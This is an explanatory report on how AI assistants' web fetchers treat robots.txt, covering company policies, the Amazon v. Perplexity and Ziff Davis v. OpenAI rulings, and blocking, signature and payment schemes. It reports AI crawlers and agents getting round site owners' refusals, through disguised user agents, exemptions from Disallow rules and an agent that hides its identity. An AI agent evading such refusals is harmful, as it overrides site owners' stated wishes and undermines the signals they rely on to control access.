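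Cloudflare said that Perplexity started under its own name and switched to a disguise after a refusal. The accusation against Meta is different, because its assistant Muse uses an unnamed browser from the start and Meta has said so publicly. Site owners can therefore know that Muse may be among their visitors, but not which visitor it is. Meta seems to accept that this is a problem. It has begun work with partners on an open standard that would let personal assistants identify themselves to websites, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Сайти блокують асистент Muse від Meta*, an October report on sites that were blocking Muse as a harmful bot.

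## Does robots.txt apply when an assistant fetches a page for a user?

OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, Meta and Amazon all say their programs may ignore robots.txt when fetching a page in response to a user's request. Anthropic says its equivalent program obeys the file. RFC 9309 has no rule for such visits, so each company has decided for itself. The exemption is easy to defend when a user pastes in an address and asks for a summary of that page, but much harder to defend when an assistant picks 200 pages itself or returns to a site every morning while its user is asleep.

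### Five companies and one exception

The wording below comes from the documentation of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. Perplexity's position is as Search Engine Journal reports it.

| Company | User-triggered fetcher | Company's position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent and others | The fetchers "generally ignore" the rules |
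| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | The fetcher generally ignores the file |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | The fetcher "may bypass" the rules |
| Amazon | Amzn-User | The fetcher "may not follow all" directives |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Site owners can use the file to block the fetcher |

The five companies that claim an exemption all justify it by saying that a user started the request. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon word their exemptions so loosely that they could obey a rule on one visit and ignore it on the next. A site owner who disallows ChatGPT-User therefore can't tell what effect the rule will have. PPC Land points out that owners who disallow both of OpenAI's live programs may lose more than they gain. OpenAI honours the rule against OAI-SearchBot, so the site disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, but ChatGPT-User may still fetch its pages.

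OpenAI adopted its position on 9 December 2025. Until then, its documentation had presented robots.txt as a control for all three of its main programs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The new version mentioned only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. PPC Land concluded that ChatGPT-User would now ignore the file, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

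Google's exemption is older than its AI agents. An earlier version of Google's documentation already said that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Its two examples were Site Verifier, which checks that somebody controls a website, and a program that retrieves an RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's new articles. Neither was likely to upset a site owner, because the person who asks for verification is normally the owner, and publishers offer feeds for programs to fetch.

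On 20 March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to the same category. Agents that run on Google's computers use this name when they browse the web and carry out tasks for users. Google-Agent visits sites whose owners have not requested a visit, but Google applied the existing exemption to it without giving a new reason. In November Google published a guide for owners who want to make sure Google-Agent can access their sites.

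Meta has extended the exemption further. An earlier version of its documentation said that Meta-ExternalFetcher could bypass robots.txt because it retrieved individual links for users. The current version adds that the fetcher supports "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities". A user's request for one page doesn't justify exempting Meta's work on its own agents. Meta does not say whether a user initiates every fetch made for this purpose.

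Amazon comes closest to separating user-initiated visits from automated ones within a single fetcher. It says that a user can initiate Amzn-User's actions, but also that "automated crawling" by its named programs respects robots.txt. Together, these statements seem to exempt only visits that a user started, though Amazon doesn't say how it would class a scheduled task. When its programs do consult robots.txt, they may use a copy up to 30 days old, and they treat a file they can't fetch as if it didn't exist. Both practices are looser than RFC 9309, which sets a 24-hour limit on copies and a stricter rule for failing servers.

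Amazon also expects more of other companies' fetchers than it promises for its own. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon changed its robots.txt file to disallow ChatGPT-User.

Anthropic confirmed in February 2026 that ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User all respect robots.txt. The company also says its bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to check for human visitors. These commitments cover the three named bots. Anthropic deals separately with Claude-Agent, its hosted browsers, so the commitments don't establish how Claude behaves when it operates a browser.

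### Is an assistant like a browser?

The argument for exempting user-requested fetches from robots.txt is that a person asked for the page, a browser would not have checked robots.txt before opening it for them, and the assistant is the person's tool just as the browser is. If all three claims are true, it would be strange for the same reader's access to a page to depend on which software they used.

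The claim about browsers is the best supported. Chrome does not check robots.txt when someone types in an address, and the standard, RFC 9309, doesn't require it to. The introduction to RFC 9309 distinguishes browsers, which display web pages, from crawlers, which it describes as "automated clients". Its example of a crawler is a search engine's program that follows links to build an index.

It is unclear whether this definition covers an AI assistant, because "automated" could describe a program that starts without a person or one that a person starts and then leaves to run. Koster's 1994 text more narrowly described robots as programs that traverse many pages by retrieving the ones they link to. A program that fetches one page and stops doesn't fit that description, but one that follows links through a site does, even if a person started it. Neither text exempts a program because a person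 wanted the results, and Koster counted programs that users ran from their own browsers as robots.

The claim that a person asked for the page is often true only in a loose sense. Someone who asks an assistant for the quietest dishwasher wants an answer, and the software decides which sites to visit, which the user may never have heard of. Search crawlers also collect pages to answer people's questions, but they do so before anyone asks. A defender of the exemption could reply that people also delegate such choices to other people, such as a librarian who chooses sources for a reader. But a librarian reads a few pages at human speed, and few readers have one available all day.

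Being a tool doesn't by itself exempt an assistant from robots.txt, which has always applied to tools such as Googlebot through the people who run them. The comparison with a browser has to rest on how closely the user directs the tool and what the user gets from it. A browser opens the page its user picked and shows all of it, including any advertisements and subscription offers. An assistant usually returns a summary. David Buttle of the publishers' coalition SPUR argues in Press Gazette that such summaries replace visits to news sites and cut the money publishers can make from them.

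The objection that assistants deprive sites of revenue and change how pages reach readers can go too far. Ad blockers also deprive sites of revenue, and screen readers for blind people also change how a page reaches its reader. Google's list of fetchers exempt from robots.txt includes Read Aloud, which reads a page out in a synthetic voice at a user's request. A rule against every program that comes between a page and its reader would shut out people who depend on such programs. Lost revenue is also a different problem from the overloaded servers and useless index entries that led Koster to propose robots.txt. Still, the protocol has never required an owner to give a reason for a Disallow line.

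All five companies overlook a distinction that seems important here. A Disallow rule in a "*" group may date from 2010, when its author was thinking of search engines. A company can reasonably say that the author never considered a visit on behalf of a reader. It can't say this about an owner who has written the following:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

This owner knew ChatGPT-User by name, probably knew what it was for, and refused it anyway. If ChatGPT-User fetches the page, OpenAI is overriding a clear refusal. This may still be justified, since it is debatable whether a website should be able to choose its readers' software. But that argument is about who should decide, and it needs more support than the fact that a user made the request.

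### Four kinds of request

How well the exemption holds up depends on what the user asked for. The table compares four tasks, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Task | Who chooses the pages | Pages fetched | Pages a person might open instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a page whose address the user pasted | The user | 1 | 1 |
| Research a question | Mostly the software | 200 | 10 |
| Send a digest of two home pages every morning | The user, once | 730 a year | 2 on each morning they feel like reading |
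| Buy an item through the user's account | The user chooses the shop, the software the steps | 8 | 8 |

The exemption is most convincing when the user names the page. The assistant's visit replaces the user's own, and the user could have opened the page with an ad blocker anyway. Yet ChatGPT obeyed robots.txt for this task in Search Engine World's test. If ChatGPT treats pages it finds itself differently, OpenAI is obeying robots.txt in the case where it has the best reason to ignore it.

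A research task is different because the user never chose most of the pages, and it may also involve a lot of traffic. A person who spent two minutes on each of 200 pages would need six hours and 40 minutes. An assistant that finished in ten minutes would open 20 pages a minute. If all of them were on one site, that would be 20 times the one page a minute that Koster recommended to robot writers in 1993. If they were spread evenly over 100 sites, the two requests to each would be a negligible load, although many users' assistants together could still be a burden.

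An assistant that follows links from one page to the next is selecting the pages itself, even if it spreads out its requests. This is what Koster's 1994 text described, so robots.txt should apply. Obeying it would usually be a minor inconvenience for the user. The assistant could skip the forbidden pages and list them, and the user could open any that matter in a browser. This also answers much of Perplexity's complaint about people researching a medical condition, since they could still reach the information by clicking a link.

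With a daily digest, the user's request may be months old by the time the assistant fetches a page. Suppose someone sets up a digest of two home pages, reads it for 30 days and then forgets to cancel it. Over a year, the assistant makes 730 requests on a timer, and the user reads the results of only 60. Almost any definition of "automated client" would cover this. RSS readers also check for new articles on a schedule, but publishers invite them to by providing a feed.

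Digests also make it harder to treat each fetch as belonging to one person. If 10,000 users want the same home page at seven in the morning, the company can fetch it separately for each of them, but the site then has to handle 10,000 requests. If the company instead fetches the page once and reuses the copy, it puts much less load on the server, but it is then collecting pages to serve many people, as a search engine does. TollBit's 2025 test showed that ChatGPT already shares copies between users to some extent.

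Robots.txt is a poor guide to whether an assistant should make a purchase through a user's account. Online shops often disallow their shopping carts and checkout pages because search engines have no use for them. An assistant that followed those rules literally could not buy anything, even from a shop that would welcome the order. The shop also has better controls, because the customer has logged in and accepted its terms, and the shop can ask for confirmation before it takes payment.

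Shops also object to such assistants for different reasons than publishers do. A shop receives the order but loses the browsing that sells advertisements and other products. Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet", the e-commerce consultant Scot Wingo told Modern Retail (2025). A shop owner can't use Allow and Disallow to express a condition such as "ask the customer first". Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has tried to get round this limit by adding warning text to its merchants' robots.txt files. According to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, Shopify's policy requires agents that buy things to include a human review step, and directs their developers to Shopify's checkout technology. Developers have to read and apply these terms themselves, because the protocol gives a crawler no way to interpret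 them.

A website can't apply different rules to these tasks, because a fetcher uses the same name for all of them. The company that runs the assistant could, because it knows whether the user pasted an address, asked a general question or set the task to run on a timer.

### The publishers' letter

Press Gazette reported on 2 December that Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) had written to the five companies that claim an exemption, asking whether they would respect publishers' controls. The coalition began in February 2026 and had more than 80 members in over 20 countries by October, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*. SPUR also asked for a timetable for any changes, and for reasons from any company that planned to keep fetching pages against a robots.txt rule. It added that it would look to protect its publishers'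 rights if it had to. Press Gazette's report includes no answers from the five companies.

The letter accompanies a common position that SPUR has drawn up for its members. The position covers any use of content that a machine makes possible, such as analysing, translating, summarising, storing, indexing or reformatting it. In SPUR's view, all of these uses must comply with the publisher's controls, whether set in robots.txt or elsewhere.

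SPUR's position is as sweeping as the exemption it opposes. Taken literally, it would let publishers use robots.txt to switch off a browser's translation button and reading mode. It makes no distinction between the summary of a single page and the unread digest, and neither do the five companies in arguing for the exemption. Publishers may have asked for more than they expect to get, because many of them want payment. Reach, a large British newspaper group, already has a deal under which Amazon pays according to how much its Nova model and Alexa assistant use Reach's content. SPUR has also published a standard for AI agents to record and report the content they use, which would make more such deals possible, though a company has less reason to sign one if it believes it may fetch the pages anyway.

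Amazon's place on the list is awkward for publishers, because Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, had supported Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. The group argued that publishers couldn't protect the income that pays for journalism if they couldn't keep out other companies' AI agents.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The lawsuit concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can find products on Amazon and buy them. According to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing*, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September 2025 that Comet had no permission to do this. Perplexity released Comet free to the public on 2 October, and Amazon sued in early November.

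The National Law Review explains that Perplexity had also decided against a user-agent name that would show when the Assistant was active. Such a name would have let Amazon block the agent without blocking customers using Comet as an ordinary browser.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), to win under the CFAA Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports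 that she thought Amazon likely to succeed because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. The order never took effect because Perplexity appealed and the courts suspended it.

On appeal, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, while Perplexity said Amazon was trying to stifle AI rivals. Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, joined the digital rights group EFF in a brief supporting Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

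At the hearing, one of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Amazon had a case if Perplexity had used the key, but not if the customer had opened the door and only taken advice on where to go.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided that the user, not Perplexity, had gained access. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read as a person or a legal entity such as a company. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so only the user or Perplexity could have gained access.

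To choose between them, the court looked at how Comet works. *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the opinion's description. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant carries them out in the user's browser. The requests to Amazon therefore come from the user's computer. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, a point that Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) identifies as central to the result. Following an earlier Supreme Court decision, the Ninth Circuit understood "access" as entering a computer system, and on the evidence so far only the user had entered Amazon's.

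The court was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, although companies can sue under it, and courts are supposed to resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. The judges worried that under Amazon's reading, prosecutors might charge ordinary customers with conspiracy, or with aiding a crime, for asking an AI assistant to shop for them.

The ruling is less persuasive on the California statute, which also covers a person who causes the access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that this law is broader than the CFAA but that the court's reasoning was largely the same for both. The user caused the visit by asking for the product, but Perplexity's servers decided how the Assistant should move around Amazon's site, so Perplexity arguably helped cause it too.

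### How much the ruling settles

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its two claims with the evidence it had presented. It sent the case back to the district court, so Amazon has not lost, although Press Gazette says it has. The judges expressly left open the possibility that Amazon could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to have entered Amazon's computers itself.

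The Ninth Circuit judges also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass. Their ruling also does not prevent Amazon from restricting agents through its terms of service.

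The decision concerns who counts as entering a computer under an anti-hacking law, not whether an assistant should read robots.txt. An operator can comply with that law and still ignore a site's wishes. Describing the Assistant as a tool doesn't help the five companies on this point, for the same reason it wouldn't help Googlebot.

The result may also not cover the fetchers in the first table. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that ChatGPT-User's requests come from, and Google-Agent runs on Google's infrastructure. In both cases the AI company's computers contact the website directly, which Perplexity's did not. The National Law Review lists this among the facts that could change the outcome, along with an agent that acts without a specific instruction, a provider that controls the login details, and an agent that gets around technical barriers. A daily digest that runs on the provider's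 servers could meet the conditions about instructions and login details if its user has stored a newspaper password with the provider.

The ruling therefore gives the most protection to agents that run on the user's own computer, which are also the hardest for websites to recognise. Comet's Assistant didn't identify itself. A named fetcher that runs from published addresses is easier to block, and the company running it has a weaker claim that the user was the one visiting. Some assistants can already switch between running on the company's servers and running on the user's computer, as OpenAI's Dots can when a site blocks its cloud browser.

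## What can a website do when a crawler ignores its file?

A website can refuse to send pages to a crawler that ignores robots.txt, provided it can recognise the crawler. That is easy when the crawler uses its own name but hard when it poses as a browser. Stronger blocking methods also turn away some readers, archives and researchers. Since 2025, Cloudflare and others have promoted signatures that let a crawler prove its identity, and fees for each page it fetches.

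### Blocks, tests and decoys

A website owner can block a crawler by name with one rule in the server's settings, which makes the server return a 403 code instead of the page. The other measures take more work or outside help.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by name | Crawlers that ignore robots.txt under their own names | Crawlers that change their names | Archives and researchers whose crawlers appear on copied blocklists |
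| Refusal by address | Crawlers from known addresses, whatever they call themselves | Crawlers that rent new addresses or use household connections | Other customers of the same cloud or VPN company |
| Detection by a network company | Many disguised crawlers | Some AI agents inside real browsers | Readers with unusual browsers, new search engines |
| A test before the page loads | Simple scripts | Operators willing to pay for computing power | Readers with old phones or without JavaScript, archives |
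| Decoy pages | Crawlers that follow every link | Fetchers that request a single page | Archives that don't consult robots.txt |

Liu and colleagues measured how many of the 10,000 most popular websites of October 2024 refused crawlers by name. They visited each site with an automated browser that identified itself as Chrome, then again under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They counted a site as blocking if it sent its page to "Chrome" but an error or a block page to the Anthropic names. They found 1,433 such sites, or 14%. Only 35 of these also explicitly restricted the two crawlers in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt files miss most sites that refuse crawlers this way.

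Another 1,487 sites returned an error even to "Chrome". The researchers attribute these errors to defences against automated browsers, though some of the sites may have been faulty. If the researchers are right, about 15% of popular websites blocked a university study, probably without anyone deciding to.

A network company such as Cloudflare can recognise some disguised crawlers because it sees traffic to many sites at once. A program that opens three pages on one site may look like a reader, but not if it opens three pages on each of 50,000 sites within the hour. But the site owner has to trust the company's judgement. When Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's Block AI Bots setting, which an owner turns on with one click, Cloudflare did not publish a list of the crawlers it covered. The researchers sent requests under more than 600 names to their own site behind Cloudflare, first with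 the setting off and then with it on. The setting blocked 17 AI crawlers but let through others, including OAI-SearchBot and Applebot. An owner may reasonably want to admit these two because they can help readers find a site, but an owner who wanted to keep out all AI crawlers would not have known about the exceptions.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Being on the list does not guarantee a crawler access, since Block AI Bots blocked GPTBot even though it was listed. But a crawler that is not on the list faces more obstacles, because another Cloudflare setting covered all the unverified AI crawlers that the researchers studied.

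A website can also make every unfamiliar visitor pass a test before the page loads. A person has to solve a CAPTCHA, but some tests use proof of work, which gives the puzzle to the visitor's computer. One example is Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025. The browser combines text from the server with a number and runs both through a hash function, which scrambles them. It has to guess numbers until one produces a rare result, but the server can check the answer with a single calculation.

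Suppose one guess in 65,536 solves the puzzle. A laptop that makes 100,000 guesses a second would take about two-thirds of a second on average, and an old phone that makes 10,000 would take nearly seven seconds. A company that crawled a million pages at the laptop's speed, with a new puzzle for each page, would need about 182 hours of processor time, which 100 processors could supply in under two hours. The puzzle is therefore a minor expense for a large AI company. It works mainly against simple scripts that can't run it, but it also blocks many archive crawlers and text-only browsers for the same reason.

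A decoy is a page behind a link that browsers don't display. A crawler that follows every link in a page's code will request the decoy, which reveals that it is a crawler. Liu and colleagues cite Cloudflare's Labyrinth, which serves such crawlers fake content. The site's owner can also disallow the decoys in robots.txt, so that crawlers that obey the file don't request them. This makes decoys the fairest measure in the table, because they detect crawlers by behavior rather than appearance. They can still catch an archive that has stopped consulting robots.txt for good reasons, and the archive may then preserve the fake pages as though the site had published them.

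### How a crawler can sign its requests

Blocking becomes less of a guessing game if welcome crawlers can prove who they are. Published address lists already help, but they have drawbacks. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that many operators rent addresses from cloud companies, so an address may not show who is using it. Dedicated addresses are expensive and can come with a bad reputation from an earlier user. Their draft describes a protocol usually called Web Bot Auth, which identifies a crawler by a cryptographic signature instead:

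1. The operator generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, and anyone can use the public key to check signatures made with the private one.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
3. The crawler signs each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the location of the directory, along with the times when the signature was made and when it expires. Three extra headers contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the directory's location.
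4. The site, or a network company acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
5. The site then applies its own policy. It may admit the crawler, slow it down or refuse it.

An impostor can copy Google's user-agent name but can't produce a valid signature without Google's private key. The signature proves only that someone with a key from that directory signed the request. If the site already knows that the directory belongs to Google, it can identify the crawler as Google's. If the directory is on an unfamiliar domain, the site can tell only that the same party has returned. A valid signature isn't evidence of good conduct, because a scraper could register a domain, sign every request correctly, copy the whole site, and start again the next day on another domain. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say the protocol is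 for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

A crawler's signature can also be stolen. If it covers only the site's name, the thief can use it to request any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours and suggests that operators also sign the page's path. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its directory, but sites with a stored copy may keep accepting the thief's requests for a while.

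Web Bot Auth would not have exposed the disguised requests in the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request shows nothing about its sender, who could be a person or a program. But the protocol could help with disputes over shared services such as BrowserBase. Perplexity said Cloudflare had mistaken BrowserBase's traffic for Perplexity's. A request can have two signatures, one from an AI agent and one from the company whose browser the agent is using. If BrowserBase and its customers had all signed their requests, a website could have told them apart.

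The protocol is not yet a standard. The IETF set up a working group for it, and the group's charter page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, gives April 2026 as the target for submitting the main specifications for approval. The proposal by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google was still a first working-group draft on 1 September.

Some companies already use Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing automated requests. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, a guide from a company that sells website-auditing software, reports that OpenAI signs its agents' requests and that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, does so by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the websites they serve. Lumar still calls the protocol niche on the open web. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests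 and that sites should keep checking IP addresses and user-agent names. A site that refused all unsigned requests under Google-Agent's name would therefore turn away some real ones.

### Blocking by default

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare changed its default settings for new customers. According to EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping*, new websites on Cloudflare's network would block all AI crawlers unless their owners chose otherwise. AlternativeTo's *Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default and launches Pay Per Crawl* adds that Cloudflare asks owners whether to admit AI crawlers when they set up a site. The default therefore matters most for owners who have no firm view or skip the question.

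There are probably many such owners. Liu and colleagues found that only 107 of 1,875 popular sites on Cloudflare, or 5.7%, had turned on Block AI Bots when it was optional. A default also protects small publishers and artists who have never heard of robots.txt. But it makes a block a weaker sign of what the owner wants. A crawler's operator could fairly assume that those 107 sites had chosen to block it, but not that a new site using Cloudflare's default settings had.

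### Paying for a page

Cloudflare announced a way to charge crawlers on the same day. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a private trial in which a publisher sets one price per request for its whole site, then chooses whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or block it. The scheme uses 402 ("Payment Required"), a status code that had existed for decades with almost no use. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, a guide for crawler operators, gives an example with a price of one cent:

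| Step | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crawler | Signed request for the page |
| 2 | Cloudflare | Code 402, with the header "crawler-price: USD 0.01" |
| 3 | Crawler | The same request, signed again, with "crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01" |
| 4 | Cloudflare | Code 200 and the page, with "crawler-charged: USD 0.01" |

A crawler can skip the first exchange by stating the most it will pay. If it offers up to five cents for a one-cent page, it pays one cent. If the page costs ten cents, the crawler gets a 402 response stating the price. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the publisher.

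The scheme depends on Web Bot Auth, because without signatures a scraper could charge its crawling to someone else's account. In December 2025 Cloudflare (2025) began requiring the signature to cover the price header as well, so that nobody could alter the offer in transit. It also gave verified crawlers a list of the sites that charge, so they no longer had to find those sites by trial and error.

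A publisher can set a charge for a crawler whose operator has no Cloudflare account, but the crawler can't pay and so doesn't get the page. Cloudflare describes this as a way to block the crawler while signaling to its operator that a deal is possible. EMARKETER names the publishers Condé Nast, Time, AP, Adweek and Fortune among the early adopters, but the scheme also needs AI companies that would rather pay than do without the page or get it from a scraping service.

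A price per fetch also poorly reflects what AI companies gain from a page. A company could pay one cent for an article, store it and use it in 10,000 answers, and the publisher would still earn one cent. A company that fetched the same unchanged page every day for a year would pay $3.65 and gain almost nothing from the later visits. The charge would discourage these repeat visits and save publishers some server costs, but it would not pay for much journalism.

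Cloudflare seems to have reached a similar conclusion. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in 2026 Cloudflare introduced a different model, Pay Per Use, which is meant to pay publishers when their content appears in results or creates value in some other way. One partner is the search company Ceramic.ai, which, according to PPC Land, pays publishers who opt in each time their content appears in its search results, rather than each time a crawler visits. This ties the payment more closely to the benefit, but it is harder for publishers to check, because their own logs show a crawler's visits but not the answers an AI company gives its users.

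Evidence of payments in 2026 comes mainly from negotiated contracts. IT Brief reports that Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI platforms in the past year. That shows a market exists, but not how much the platforms paid or whether Cloudflare's tools contributed to the deals. No public total appears to exist for what crawler operators have paid through Pay Per Crawl. Until Cloudflare or a publisher releases one, the scheme is better evidence that charging is technically possible than that AI companies will pay.

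### A licence in the robots.txt file

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site state its terms without depending on one network company. The RSL Collective launched it in September 2025 with support from companies including Reddit and Yahoo. A site's owner adds a "License" line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable file, which lists the uses the owner permits and on what terms. The owner might ask for credit, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI answer draws on the page.

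The collective also wants to negotiate on behalf of its members, as music-rights societies do for songwriters. This could help small publishers more than the file format does, because they have little leverage alone, but only if the members can all hold out for acceptable terms. RFC 9309 doesn't define a License line, so a crawler can ignore one and still follow the standard. To enforce the license terms, a site owner still has to block crawlers at the server.

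### Who controls the gate

Most owners can't run these defences themselves, so they leave the work to a network company. Harrison quotes an AI search-optimisation firm that accuses Cloudflare of trying to become "the toll collector on the information superhighway". He also quotes the argument that charging an AI agent means charging its user. Harrison replies that users have always funded free websites by looking at advertisements, which agents don't do.

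Cloudflare answers the charge of gatekeeping by saying that the site owner decides. Its pay-per-crawl announcement presents the tools as giving creators control over who gets their work and at what price. This is a good answer for a publisher that has studied the options and chosen one, but less convincing for an owner who accepted the default or turned on a block without knowing which crawlers it covered. Cloudflare also decides which bots to verify, and both publishers and crawler operators need a Cloudflare account to use Pay Per Crawl.

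Web Bot Auth is more open than the payment scheme. Any operator can publish a key on its own domain and any site can check it, without an agreement between them or Cloudflare's approval. Even so, the protocol met strong opposition at a working-group meeting in Montréal in November 2025, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). Daniel Gillmor expected its overall effect to be a fast lane for companies with plenty of resources. He gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, which might want a bot to see the prices an anonymous shopper sees. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could block it or show it different prices.

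Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care who a bot belongs to, or only how it behaves. Even Mark Nottingham, who represented the original case for the work, saw a risk that it would favour a few large bots as they built up reputations. Meunier replied that the aim was to get bots fair access to the web. One of the group's chairs ended by acknowledging that many people in the room disagreed with its charter.

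The charter is meant to limit the danger. It covers web archives as well as AI companies, requires the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and excludes any system for rating bots. But a site owner who learns a crawler's name still has to decide whether to trust it. If the standard doesn't help with that decision, most owners will probably rely on Cloudflare or a competitor that has watched the crawler on thousands of other sites.

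Eric Rescorla, who argued at the meeting that anonymous browsing is worth protecting, has since proposed an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that would let a site tell wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the number of requests, without linking each request to a particular sender. That would suit a price-checking bot or a small research project much better than a public name. But a publisher that wants to sell a licence needs to know who is crawling its site. The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting gave the two proposals 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

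A powerful gatekeeper can also do things that publishers can't do alone. Cloudflare's *Recent news* lists July 2026 headlines from NBC News and The Register about a deadline after which Cloudflare would stop crawlers that combine search with AI training from accessing pages with advertising. Hardly any publisher can risk blocking Googlebot alone, but Google could not easily ignore a block across a large part of the web. The same power would be alarming if Cloudflare used it against a small search engine or an archive, which could not push back as Google can.

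Liu and colleagues recommend that companies selling these blocks publish the names of the crawlers each one covers. An owner could then check the list before turning on a block, and a researcher whose crawler was listed by mistake would at least know whom to ask.

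## What do courts and regulators make of robots.txt?

In the United States, a federal judge has compared robots.txt to a sign on a lawn and ruled that ignoring the file doesn't illegally circumvent a technical protection measure. American website owners therefore have to rely on something else, such as a contract, a CAPTCHA or the crawler operator's own promises. European Union law gives the file more legal force. Copyright owners there can use it to opt their works out of text and data mining, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine AI companies that have no policy for respecting such opt-outs. Competition authorities have instead dealt with individual companies. The UK's regulator made Google offer an opt-out from AI search, and Meta put new crawling terms on hold after courts and regulators intervened.

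### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis, whose brands include CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that GPTBot had copied its websites even though their robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. Most of its claims concerned copyright and trademarks, but one relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Section 1201 is attractive to publishers because it concerns how a company obtained a work, so a claim might succeed even if a court decided that training on the work was lawful. American appeals courts disagree about how closely the legality of obtaining a work is linked to the legality of using it.

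Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the section 1201 claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* on 15 December 2025 (Stein, 2025). He explained that a measure controls access only if a visitor has to apply some information, process or treatment to get in, such as a password. A crawler can fetch a disallowed page by simply ignoring the request in robots.txt, so Stein thought the file controlled access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. He added that ignoring the file would not be circumvention anyway, because circumvention means disabling a measure, as a hacker or codebreaker does.

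Ziff Davis asked to add new allegations that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt, that OpenAI's employees had found that obeying the file hindered their work, and that the company had then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Stein (2025) refused the request three days after his first ruling, although judges assume at this stage that a plaintiff's allegations are true. Even on Ziff Davis's account, he wrote, the file had no effect on a bot unless its maker chose to obey it. Nobody has yet proved the allegations. GPTBot did obey full bans in the two university experiments described earlier, but those covered other websites in 2024 and early 2025.

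Ziff Davis had pointed to a 2007 case in which a Pennsylvania court treated robots.txt as a technological measure. That case involved the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive's software enforced the file at the time, so users couldn't see the archived pages. The judge also warned against applying the finding to robots.txt in general.

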